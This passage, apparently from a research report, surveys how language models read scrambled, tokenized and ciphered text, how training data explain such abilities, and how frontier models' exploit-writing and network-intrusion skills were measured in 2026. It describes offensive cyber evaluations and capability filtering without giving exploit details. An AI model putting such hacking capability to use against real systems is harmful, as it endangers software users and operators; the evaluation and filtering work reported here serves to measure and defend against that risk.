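A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. The same is true of the logit lens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, therefore treats its logit lens results as evidence of what researchers can decode, not of what causes the output. To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change or remove that information and see whether the model's behavior changes.

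Kaplan and colleagues deleted the feedforward results that carried the whole word, which involved only about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could find in the hidden states then fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of results at random had little effect.

Next, they asked the model for countries' capitals. It answered 95% correctly when the country's name was a single token and 88% when they split the name in two. Deleting results at random lowered the score to 74%, probably because this also damaged the model's recall of facts, but deleting the results that carried the country's name lowered it to 41%. The difference between 74% and 41% is good evidence that the model needs the rebuilt name to answer.

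Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied text split into single characters. They looked for the usual tokens in the hidden states and then removed them:

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w_t \rangle\, w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the direction that represents the word $t$. If $w_t$ has length 1, the formula subtracts exactly the part of the hidden state that points in this direction.

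Three models did much worse on multiple-choice questions when the removal began in the early layers, but hardly any worse when it began in the late ones. Part of this difference is expected, because a removal that began early also continued through all the later layers. But since late removal did little harm, the models had probably finished using the rebuilt words by then. The researchers also blocked attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers, and the models rebuilt fewer words, as expected if attention gathers the letters.

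These experiments support the view that models read single characters by first rebuilding words. But the share of words that the researchers could find is a poor guide to which model reads best. These are the results on a set of easy science questions:

| Model | Usual tokens found in hidden states | Score with usual tokens | Points lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | 3.5 |
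| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | 35.8 |

Qwen lost the fewest points, though the researchers found the fewest words in its hidden states. It may represent words in a way their method often misses, or it may need fewer of them. Timing also seems to matter. In its early layers, Llama rebuilt only about a quarter of the words, and it rebuilt most of the others too late to help much. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models rebuilt more words early and lost fewer points.

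### Scrambled words

Wang and colleagues, in *Word Form Matters*, measured how well a model rebuilds a scrambled word by comparing two hidden states at the same layer. One, $x_o$, belongs to the original word, and the other, $x_s$, to the last piece of the scrambled version:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_o \cdot x_s}{\lVert x_o \rVert\, \lVert x_s \rVert}$$

The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers used 7,556 passages containing words of at least ten letters that are normally a single token each. They scrambled some or all of the inner letters of these words, so that "relationship" might become "relatinioshp", and replaced some or all of the other words in the passage with underscores.

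Researchers checked the measure by comparing how the model continued the text after the original word and after scrambled versions of it. When one version was much more scrambled than another, the version with the lower score almost always changed the continuation more.

The scores rose as the text passed through the layers. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, they came close to 1 by the last layer, but with all the inner letters scrambled, they reached only about 0.5. Removing context made almost no difference at either level, though scores for lightly scrambled words dropped slightly when no context remained.

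This doesn't show that context is unimportant for reading scrambled text in general. Llama can't attend to later text, so the words after a scrambled word could not have affected the score. Long words are also the easiest to identify without context. A first letter, a last letter and eight or more inner letters rarely fit more than one word, while short words are more often ambiguous.

Sperduti counted the words that become ambiguous when scrambled in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English. Scrambling the inner letters makes only 1,372 of its 1.09 million distinct words (0.12%) indistinguishable from at least one other. Scrambling all the letters raises the number to 13,904 (1.27%).

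These percentages understate how often ambiguity occurs, because some ambiguous words are very common, such as "from", "there" and "three". Multiplying the number of ambiguous words by their average frequency gives about 2.5% of all the words in the corpus when only the inner letters move. The figure rises to about 36% when all the letters move, since even "who" and "how" can then be confused. A reader of the internet meme therefore seldom needs context to choose between words, while GPT-4 must have needed it often to restore fully scrambled sentences.

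Context is usually enough to identify a scrambled word that could be unscrambled in more than one way. Sperduti hid each ambiguous word and had BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks, choose among the candidates. It chose correctly in 96.6% of cases for inner scrambling and 97.0% for full scrambling. These scores are high partly because some of the words are much more common than their alternatives. Always choosing "with" over "whit", for example, would nearly always be right. BERT did worst with pairs such as "spectre" and "sceptre", choosing "spectre" in only 39% of the cases where it was the right word. BERT also had an easier task than a model reading scrambled text, because the rest of the sentence was intact and it could use the words on both sides.

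In another experiment, Sperduti trained small versions of BERT on text with the letters of each word sorted alphabetically. When the first and last letters stayed in place, the model scored 0.675 on a set of language tests, while one trained on normal text scored 0.712. With four times as much training, the first model reached 0.709. The model trained on fully sorted words stayed at 0.694 however long it trained, perhaps because full sorting destroys information that more training can't restore. The model trained on normal text did not get the extra training, so the comparison slightly favors the sorted text.

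Wang and colleagues also found that the more they scrambled a word, the more its last piece attended to the word's own pieces. In each model, certain attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, accounted for much of this attention at every level of scrambling. Some of the increase may occur simply because a scrambled word usually has more pieces to attend to than the original.

In Wang and colleagues' largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, scores for heavily scrambled words declined in the later layers, unlike in the two small models. They suggest that the model had reinterpreted these words as unrelated ones, but it might also have moved on to predicting the next token. Either way, results from small models may not hold for large ones.

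### Ciphers

Much less is known about how models process ciphers internally. In their tests with consistently replaced words, Fang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for signs that the models were decoding the text. They describe their findings as "promising, albeit weak", which fits the models' small accuracy gains from consistent replacements.

In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues applied the logit lens to three open models while the models translated common words into and out of ciphers without written reasoning. They included only prompts the models had answered correctly. When a model translated a cipher into English, the whole English word appeared in the logit lens output as one token, with no sign of letter-by-letter decoding.

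When the models wrote in a cipher, they usually formed the English word first and converted it only in the last layers. Asked to write "water" in leetspeak, which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits, as in "w4t3r", Llama 3.1 8B formed "water" around layers 22 to 24, began to break it into smaller pieces at layer 28, and produced leetspeak only in the last two layers. Qwen 3 8B went through the same steps. Earlier research found something similar in translation, where models trained mostly on English often pass through an English word before producing one in another language. With base64, however, Gemma 2 9B produced the first characters without the English word ever appearing.

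The researchers then compared the models' internal representations of ciphers and languages. In two Llama models, prompts in ten ciphers clustered together, close to some languages with little training data, such as Greenlandic. This could mean that the models treat ciphers as languages, or only that they represent all unfamiliar text similarly.

An intervention favors the second explanation. Gross and colleagues calculated the average difference between the hidden states for ROT13 text and for its English translation, then added it to Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states while the model answered questions. If the difference had represented ROT13 specifically, the model should have answered in ROT13. Instead, it often answered in languages such as Swahili, Welsh and Greek, so the difference probably represented something closer to "not English". Llama also failed all 30 of the study's ROT13 tasks,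 so it may not have had a distinct representation of ROT13.

GPT-5 got 299 of the same 300 cipher tasks right, but outsiders can't examine its hidden states. The networks these researchers looked inside had at most about 9 billion parameters, apart from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The internal evidence therefore comes mostly from models that are bad at ciphers, and it is still unknown whether models that are good at them work the same way.

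## How far the training data explain these abilities

An ability that looks untrained may come from examples in the training data that nobody noticed. The web contains typing errors, word puzzles, base64 attachments, and pages that print a text next to its translation, and a training set of trillions of tokens will include all of them. On this view, most unplanned abilities come from ordinary learning, and they surprise people only because nobody can read that much training data.

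The view that models learn these abilities from examples in their training data is plausible, and OpenAI's hand-picked chess games show that it is sometimes right. But it is easy to hold without evidence, since one can always suppose that the examples are somewhere in the text. Researchers have tested it by checking whether models do better at tasks that occur more often in the training data. They have also removed the examples and trained models on the rest. Removal is the better test because common tasks may differ from rare ones in other ways, but few people have done it because it requires training models again.

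### Translation without lessons

In 2019 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-2 could translate a little French, although they had filtered non-English pages out of its training data. Such filters miss some text in other languages. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) cites earlier findings that popular collections of supposedly English text routinely contain other languages.

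Briakou's team had access to the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They used software to label the language of each token, then looked for passages with sustained stretches in both English and another language. These made up 1.4% of the data. They then compared the sentences in each of these passages by meaning, and found at least one translated sentence in 0.34% of all passages. These passages contained more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences across 44 languages. The true number must be higher, because the method ignored translations of single words and pairs of languages that did not include English.

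Most bilingual text does not provide examples of translation. In a sample of 100 English-French passages, only about a fifth contained ordinary translations. Many of the others cited foreign titles or names, or had unrelated text in both languages on the same page. But the translations were good. A dedicated translation program trained on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The same program scored 38.1 when trained on an equal number of pairs from a standard collection.

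To find out how much PaLM's ability depended on this material, Briakou and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on samples of the same data. They first replaced the passages containing translations with other bilingual text, then removed all bilingual passages, and finally used only English. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, without any examples in the prompt:

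| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The view that models can translate because their training data contain translations is nearly right for the small model. Translations made up only 0.5% of its training data, but its score fell by more than half without them. The larger model's score fell by less than two points, and it kept 72% of its score even when it was trained only on English.

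Some of that 72% may be due to leakage, because the software meant to filter out foreign text missed some of it. Some probably comes from similarities between languages. The English-only model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, many of which share words with English. Anyone who knows English can recognise "information" in a French sentence, but not in a Korean one. On eleven other languages, most of them in different scripts, the larger model's score fell from 13.0 to 4.7 when it was trained only on English.

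The larger model may have been better at using indirect evidence, or it may have learned more from the few examples that leaked through. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a small model's failure without certain data is weak evidence that a large one would fail too.

Counting alone can't show whether translations or ordinary text taught PaLM to translate, because languages with many translations in its training data also had a lot of ordinary text (the correlation was 0.94).

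Searching the training data helped researchers elicit PaLM's translation ability. Testers usually specified the target language with an English label, such as "French:", but the researchers noticed that translations in the training data were often labeled with the language's own name, as in "Français:". With these labels, PaLM's average score for translating out of English rose from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a measure based on short strings of letters, mostly because PaLM wrote in the right language more often. When the prompt included five worked examples, the choice of label made no difference, so PaLM already had the ability.

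### Common and rare ciphers

Outsiders can't examine OpenAI's training data, but public collections of web text are a reasonable substitute. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted shift ciphers in one such collection, C4. Of the 25 possible shifts, 13, three and one were much more common than the rest. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and a shift of one is the natural choice for explaining the idea.

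The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same 100 news sentences encoded with each of the 25 shifts. They told it which shift they had used and showed it one example, but did not ask it to reason in writing. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and about half with a shift of 13. With each of the other 22 shifts, it decoded less than 3%.

A person who can move letters back by one place and by three places can also move them back by two, but GPT-4 did this correctly for only 2% of the sentences. Difficulty can't explain this pattern. GPT-4 seems to have learned three particular conversions instead of the general rule.

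A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of one and three, so frequency doesn't explain everything. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the kind of page may matter. Shifts of one and three mostly appear in texts that explain ciphers, and OpenAI's data may have contained a larger share of these than C4 does. Such texts are also likely to print the solution next to the coded text, which makes them more useful for learning the cipher than a forum post that hides it.

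GPT-4 showed the same weakness on other pairs of tasks that are about equally hard:

| Common task | Score | Rare task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web has many worked examples of it. Another pair of tasks, sorting numbers in ascending and descending order, served as a check because web text mentions the two orders about equally often. GPT-4 did about equally well on both, scoring 82% and 80%.

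A code's frequency seems to affect how well a model writes it more than how well it reads it. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay". Its variants differ in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. GPT-4 was clearly better at writing the common variants than the rare ones, but its reading accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. The researchers think removing an unfamiliar ending may be easier than producing one. A test that requires answers in an unusual format could therefore miss some of what a model can read.

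### Why wrong answers look plausible

Training data also influence which answer a model gives when it is unsure. Decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places takes the same steps whatever the sentence means. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly and only 13% of improbable ones, which researchers had made by replacing some words and shuffling the order.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an output, given the input, to two other probabilities:

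$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely that sentence is in general. A perfect decoder would give every wrong candidate a first factor of zero, so the second would not matter. A model that has only partly learned the cipher gives several candidates a first factor above zero, so it tends to choose a sentence that is more likely in general. When decoding a sentence written with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

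This tendency would help explain why models did so much worse in *CipherBank* when Li and colleagues added random errors to predictable texts.

### What reasoning changed

A year later the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*) tested a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained to write out a chain of thought. The model decoded ordinary sentences about equally well with a shift of 13 and with the rare shift of 12. Models without this training had almost always failed on the rare shift.

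The influence of the data had shrunk but not disappeared. On less probable sentences, o1 did better with the common shift than with the rare one. It also used far more tokens on the rare shift, even when it was just as accurate. A tester who used only easy sentences and looked only at accuracy would have concluded that frequency no longer mattered. The probability of the sentence also still mattered, since o1's decoding accuracy ranged from 92% on the most probable sentences to 47% on the least probable.

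*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses shift ciphers to separate the effects of frequency and complexity. Larger shifts can take more steps to decode, but the common shifts are not just the smallest ones, so researchers can vary frequency and complexity independently. McCoy and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the probability of the text still affects models that reason in writing.

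Guo and colleagues later found that models also tend to be more accurate at math when they reason in ciphers that are more common in pretraining data. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could work out small shifts without any written reasoning, so by 2025 at least one model had learned something more general than GPT-4's three conversions.

Claude's success with Byzantine musical notation, but not with slightly larger shifts, looks much like GPT-4's success with shifts of one and three but not two. Many examples in the training data explain GPT-4's result, but nobody has found web pages that would have taught Claude to read English in Byzantine notes. When a model is much better at one version of a task than at similar ones, that is a reason to look for examples in its training data, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

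### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers remove training data to keep a model from gaining an ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on pretraining data with text related to biological threats filtered out. These models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. Further training on the removed subject did not easily give them that knowledge.

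The models could still use such information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering had removed facts but not the general skill of understanding and applying them. This is strong evidence that the models' biological knowledge came from specific documents. A test without a search tool would therefore understate what someone could do with the same model and a search tool.

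Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried something similar with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October 2026 with weights (the network's parameters) that anyone can download. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful answers. It kept general programming.

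Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes. The model gets a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then has three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its own choosing. The programs include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

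| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |

The version with the material gained 57.2 points over K3 and the version without it gained 47.7, so about five-sixths of the improvement did not need the material that Moonshot removed. The removal looks more effective when measured by failures, because the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still good at hacking. In later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), it matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three simulated networks.

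Moonshot traced part of the unreleased version's hacking ability to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Those tasks trained the skill, whatever their purpose. Maier's conclusion from Moonshot's account, that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, is therefore too generous for that version. The released version is the better example of an unplanned ability, because its developer had tried to remove it.

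What remained most likely came from general training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more computing power used for later training, across hundreds of kinds of task. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as fixing one, because both require the model to follow unfamiliar code, guess how it behaves, run a test and try again.

K3's training data may also have lowered its score. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* speculates that those answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block it. If so, K3 was unusually weak at hacking for its general ability, and part of the later rise was catching up. This is a guess based on an allegation, but it is a reason not to treat 33.3% as typical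 of models with K3's general ability.

### Facts and general skill

The two removal experiments suggest that filtering works better on abilities that depend on specific facts than on abilities that follow from general skill. A model that understands programs can work out a good deal about a flaw in one, but it can't work out the properties of a particular virus from everything else it has learned.

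This hypothesis is probably right, but comparing the experiments provides poor evidence for it because they differ in several other ways. The biology researchers filtered the data before pretraining. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the released model presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about computer security. Filtering at that later stage may remove less of what a model knows.

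The tests also measured different things. The biology result concerns knowledge stored in the models, while Moonshot's test supplied the source code and a hint. The filtered biology models, too, could use dangerous information when they were given it. If Moonshot had asked its model to recall facts about known attacks without supplying any material, the filtering might have looked much more effective.

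Size may also matter. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than the models in the biology experiment, and in the translation experiment the larger model depended much less on the removed examples. Moonshot may also have filtered less strictly than researchers who wanted to eliminate the knowledge, since its stated aim was only to avoid releasing a model that would extend the frontier of hacking.

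The translation experiment is better evidence for the hypothesis, because it used the same models, filtering and test for every language. When trained without foreign text, the larger model could still partly translate languages whose words it could connect with English, but it did much worse on languages whose words it would have had to learn one by one. However, the software used to filter out foreign text may have missed more text in some scripts than in others, which could also explain this result.

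Researchers could test this directly by training two models from scratch, one with writing about computer security in its training data and one with all of it removed, then giving both a quiz on security facts and a set of practical hacking tasks. If the hypothesis is right, the filtered model should do much worse on the quiz but only a little worse on the tasks. The same comparison in biology would need tasks that supply the facts and test only the reasoning.

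### Which abilities need more than examples

The training data explain GPT-4's success with ciphers and its skill at chess very well. They also explain most of Claude's ability to name authors, which was far greater for people who had published a lot. All three abilities were stronger where the data contained more examples.

The ability to read scrambled words goes further beyond the examples in the training data. A model that had learned mainly from copies of the internet meme should struggle when the first and last letters move too. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the weaker models did struggle, but GPT-4 performed almost as well as when those letters stayed in place. This suggests that GPT-4 had learned something more general than the pattern in the meme, unless anagram puzzles or special exercises had prepared it. The best models also succeeded with random strings in base64, which shows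 that they had learned more than the examples in tutorials.

The training data also explain only part of the hacking ability, at least in K3.1 Pro. Material specific to hacking raised the score, but most of the improvement over K3 came without it.

Reading text that has been split into tokens in unusual ways is the clearest case of generalization, because training normally includes no examples of such splits. Models that do this well must have learned something about how pieces form words that holds beyond the sequences they trained on. The training data also had no examples of the codes that Fang and colleagues invented for each test, and the models improved only a little on them, so this kind of generalization has limits.

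These differences matter to a developer trying to predict a model's abilities by searching its training data. Examples of ROT13 or translation in the data would have given useful warning, if someone had thought to look for them. A search for unusual token splits would have found nothing, even though the model could read them.

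## Hacking ability that came with general skill: tests of frontier models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had equally strong models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and that they came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

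If this is right, hacking is a far more dangerous unplanned ability than naming authors or reading base64. People had also expected it, and companies and governments had tested models for it for years, but the public tests still measured this model's skill poorly.

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that can be misused, and then write an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Many flaws only make a program crash, and turning a crash into control over the program is usually the harder part. Mythos Preview improved most at this harder part.

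### What the first measurements mean

Anthropic's main comparison used the web browser Firefox. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks in early 2026. They then asked the model to exploit the flaws it had found. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000.

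The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a standard test that Anthropic based on this experiment. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered and made five attempts with each, 250 in all. To pass, it had to copy a secret file, which code on a web page can't normally do. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits (72%) and gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts.

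Nearly all 181 attacks used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage if an attacker gets control of a page, so the result shows only that the model could reliably do one difficult part of an attack on Firefox.

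Removing the two best flaws raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. After looking at a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet identified the two flaws as promising, put its effort into them and couldn't finish. Without them, it explored more widely and had more success.

The second comparison used about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for flaws by feeding programs random input. Each model got one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. Anthropic graded the worst crash the model could cause on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, which gives the attacker full control over what the program does next.

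Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten full hijacks, all in programs with the latest patches. These took 7,000 attempts, but the older models never achieved a full hijack, and an attacker who can make that many attempts won't care much about the failures.

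### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

The statement that Anthropic did not explicitly train these abilities is narrower than it sounds. Modern models are trained heavily on code, and Carlini and colleagues say the improvements that help a model repair flaws also help it exploit them.

The training data also contained writing about attacks. When the researchers asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in Linux, it occasionally referred to published walkthroughs. Anthropic describes the data only in general terms, as public web text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of it concerned security, or whether any later training tasks rewarded something close to hacking, as happened with the unreleased version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

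The statement also comes from the developer, and a company might rather say that a hacking ability emerged on its own than that it built one. This is a reason to look for other evidence, though not a reason to think the statement is false.

The best such evidence comes from a later model, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic deliberately withheld training on cyberattacks from it, as it had from Opus 4.8, according to Quartz (2026). The company's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says any hacking skill "likely" comes from general gains. Opus 5 nevertheless wrote 131 working exploits in the 250 Firefox attempts. Going from almost none to 52% without targeted training would strongly support Anthropic's explanation, but here too readers must take the company's word for what the training left out.

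The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, fits that explanation less well. On a newer version of the OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of cases and Mythos 5 in 80.0%, but Opus 5 achieved only four full hijacks, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic presents the gap as a deliberate result of not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. If that explains the gap, Mythos 5 presumably had some offensive training, and its ability was not entirely unplanned.

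The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects in *Claude Opus 5* that model size also matters, because larger models tend to gain more on the most complex tasks than on everyday ones. The two models may differ in both size and training, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed.

Hacking ability therefore looks rather like in-context learning. Anthropic probably did not aim to teach the model to hack, but training gave it a lot of relevant practice.

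### How the tests fell behind

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be compared. Mythos Preview saturated most of the tests Anthropic had been using. One of them, Cybench, consists of challenges from hacking competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges ten times each, and the model solved them every time.

CyberGym shows that a nearly saturated test can make a large gain in ability look ordinary. The test gives a model descriptions of 1,507 known flaws in real software, and the model must use each flaw to cause a crash. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview scored 72% and Opus 4.6 scored less than 1%.

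Much of this difference arises because CyberGym only requires a model to cause a crash, which Opus 4.6 could already do. A co-creator of a later benchmark complained on the website of the security company Bugcrowd that existing tests did not distinguish a crash from a complete exploit, though defenders should respond very differently to the two.

The highest achievable score on CyberGym is also probably well below 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. It suspects that the problem is larger than this, because the test rejects crashes that come from a different flaw and its instructions don't make this rule very clear. Frontier models cause some crash in more than 95% of cases, so they can lose points for misreading the rules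 rather than for lacking the skill.

In late 2025, Anthropic's researchers noticed that Opus 4.5 was already close to solving CyberGym, and they began to build harder tests from Firefox. Their Firefox exploit test did show the jump before Mythos Preview's release. The tests that missed it were mainly public ones, which most outsiders have to rely on.

The public description of what models could do was also out of date. On March 6, 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", and that this gave defenders the advantage, though the gap was unlikely to last very long. They described Opus 4.6 correctly, but Anthropic had already started using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24. A month after they wrote this, Anthropic announced that the gap had largely closed.

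The hacking tests fell short for a different reason than tests that miss a model's ability to read scrambled text or Byzantine musical notation. A tester who asks only ordinary questions, however hard, gets no hint that a model can read such text. The hacking tests gave models source code, plain English instructions and standard programming tools, which is how people use these models at work. They understated how well models could hack because their tasks were too easy or ended before the hard part began, and because better ones arrived too late. Harder tasks in the same format helped, whereas trying more kinds of input would not have.

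Anthropic responded by looking for flaws that nobody knew about. This search has no ceiling, because there is no fixed list of questions to finish, and a model can't have memorised flaws that nobody had discovered. Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities that it rated as serious, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Human experts checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. However, such a search doesn't produce a score that others can compare across models.

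### Harder tests, after the release

According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), no public test of exploit writing was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Within about six weeks, there were two public tests that were hard enough.

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 since-repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and has up to 300 turns to write an exploit. Unlike Anthropic's Firefox test, ExploitBench leaves V8's own sandbox on. A program checks for 16 separate achievements, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses.

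Counting the intermediate steps matters because a test that only counts complete exploits can hide a lot of progress. Suppose an exploit takes $n$ steps, one failure ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability $p$. Its chance of success is

$$P = p^n$$

On a task that takes 50 steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right succeeds about once in 200 tries, and one that gets 99.35% right succeeds 72% of the time. These success rates are roughly the Firefox scores of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The number of steps is invented, and real models can retry a failed step, but the arithmetic shows how steady improvement can look like no progress followed by a sudden jump.

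On ExploitBench, all the models could trigger the flaws. Only those from Opus 4.6 onwards got any further, and only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the sandbox. It reached full control on 21 of the 41 flaws, with six tries at each. No other model reached full control with the standard software, though one did on two flaws with private software built around it. The finer scale therefore shows some of the earlier progress as well as the large jump with Mythos Preview.

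Because these flaws were public, a model might have read about exploits for them, but at least one success is hard to explain that way. Lee and another expert had privately discussed a plan for exploiting one flaw and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan, and Lee knew of no published information on the technique.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws in V8, Linux and many other open-source programs. A model has two hours to turn each flaw into an attack that retrieves a secret. The main version switches off the usual defences. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15. Counting attacks that used a different flaw from the intended one raises the totals to 226 and 36, which reduces Mythos Preview's lead from about tenfold to about sixfold.

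Neither benchmark is close to saturation, although Mythos Preview's score of 157 out of 898 makes ExploitGym look harder than it is. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the flaws can lead to a full attack. On that estimate, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks.

Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks. The ExploitBench researchers checked the transcripts, and a program did the grading, which leaves little room for bias in Anthropic's favor. *ExploitGym* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks. Two companies' models had moved far ahead of Opus 4.6 within a few weeks of each other, so the ability is less likely to have come from something peculiar to Anthropic's training.

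### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, including capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

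These challenges test one skill at a time. For a more realistic test, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16, a difference of a little over a third. The improvement looks like a new ability when only complete takeovers are counted, because Opus 4.6 achieved none.

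The network had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies normally use, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in, but AISI can't tell from these tests whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The result may also understate the model's ability. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the test barely measured its skill with industrial equipment.

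AISI had also tested an early version of the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version, which took over the company network in six of ten attempts, up from three, and completed the industrial simulation in three of ten. The improvement on the company network could easily be chance, but no model had completed the industrial simulation before. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using the newer version since April 7. So for about a month, the best independent evidence on Mythos Preview came from tests of a weaker version than the one in use.

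### Break or trend

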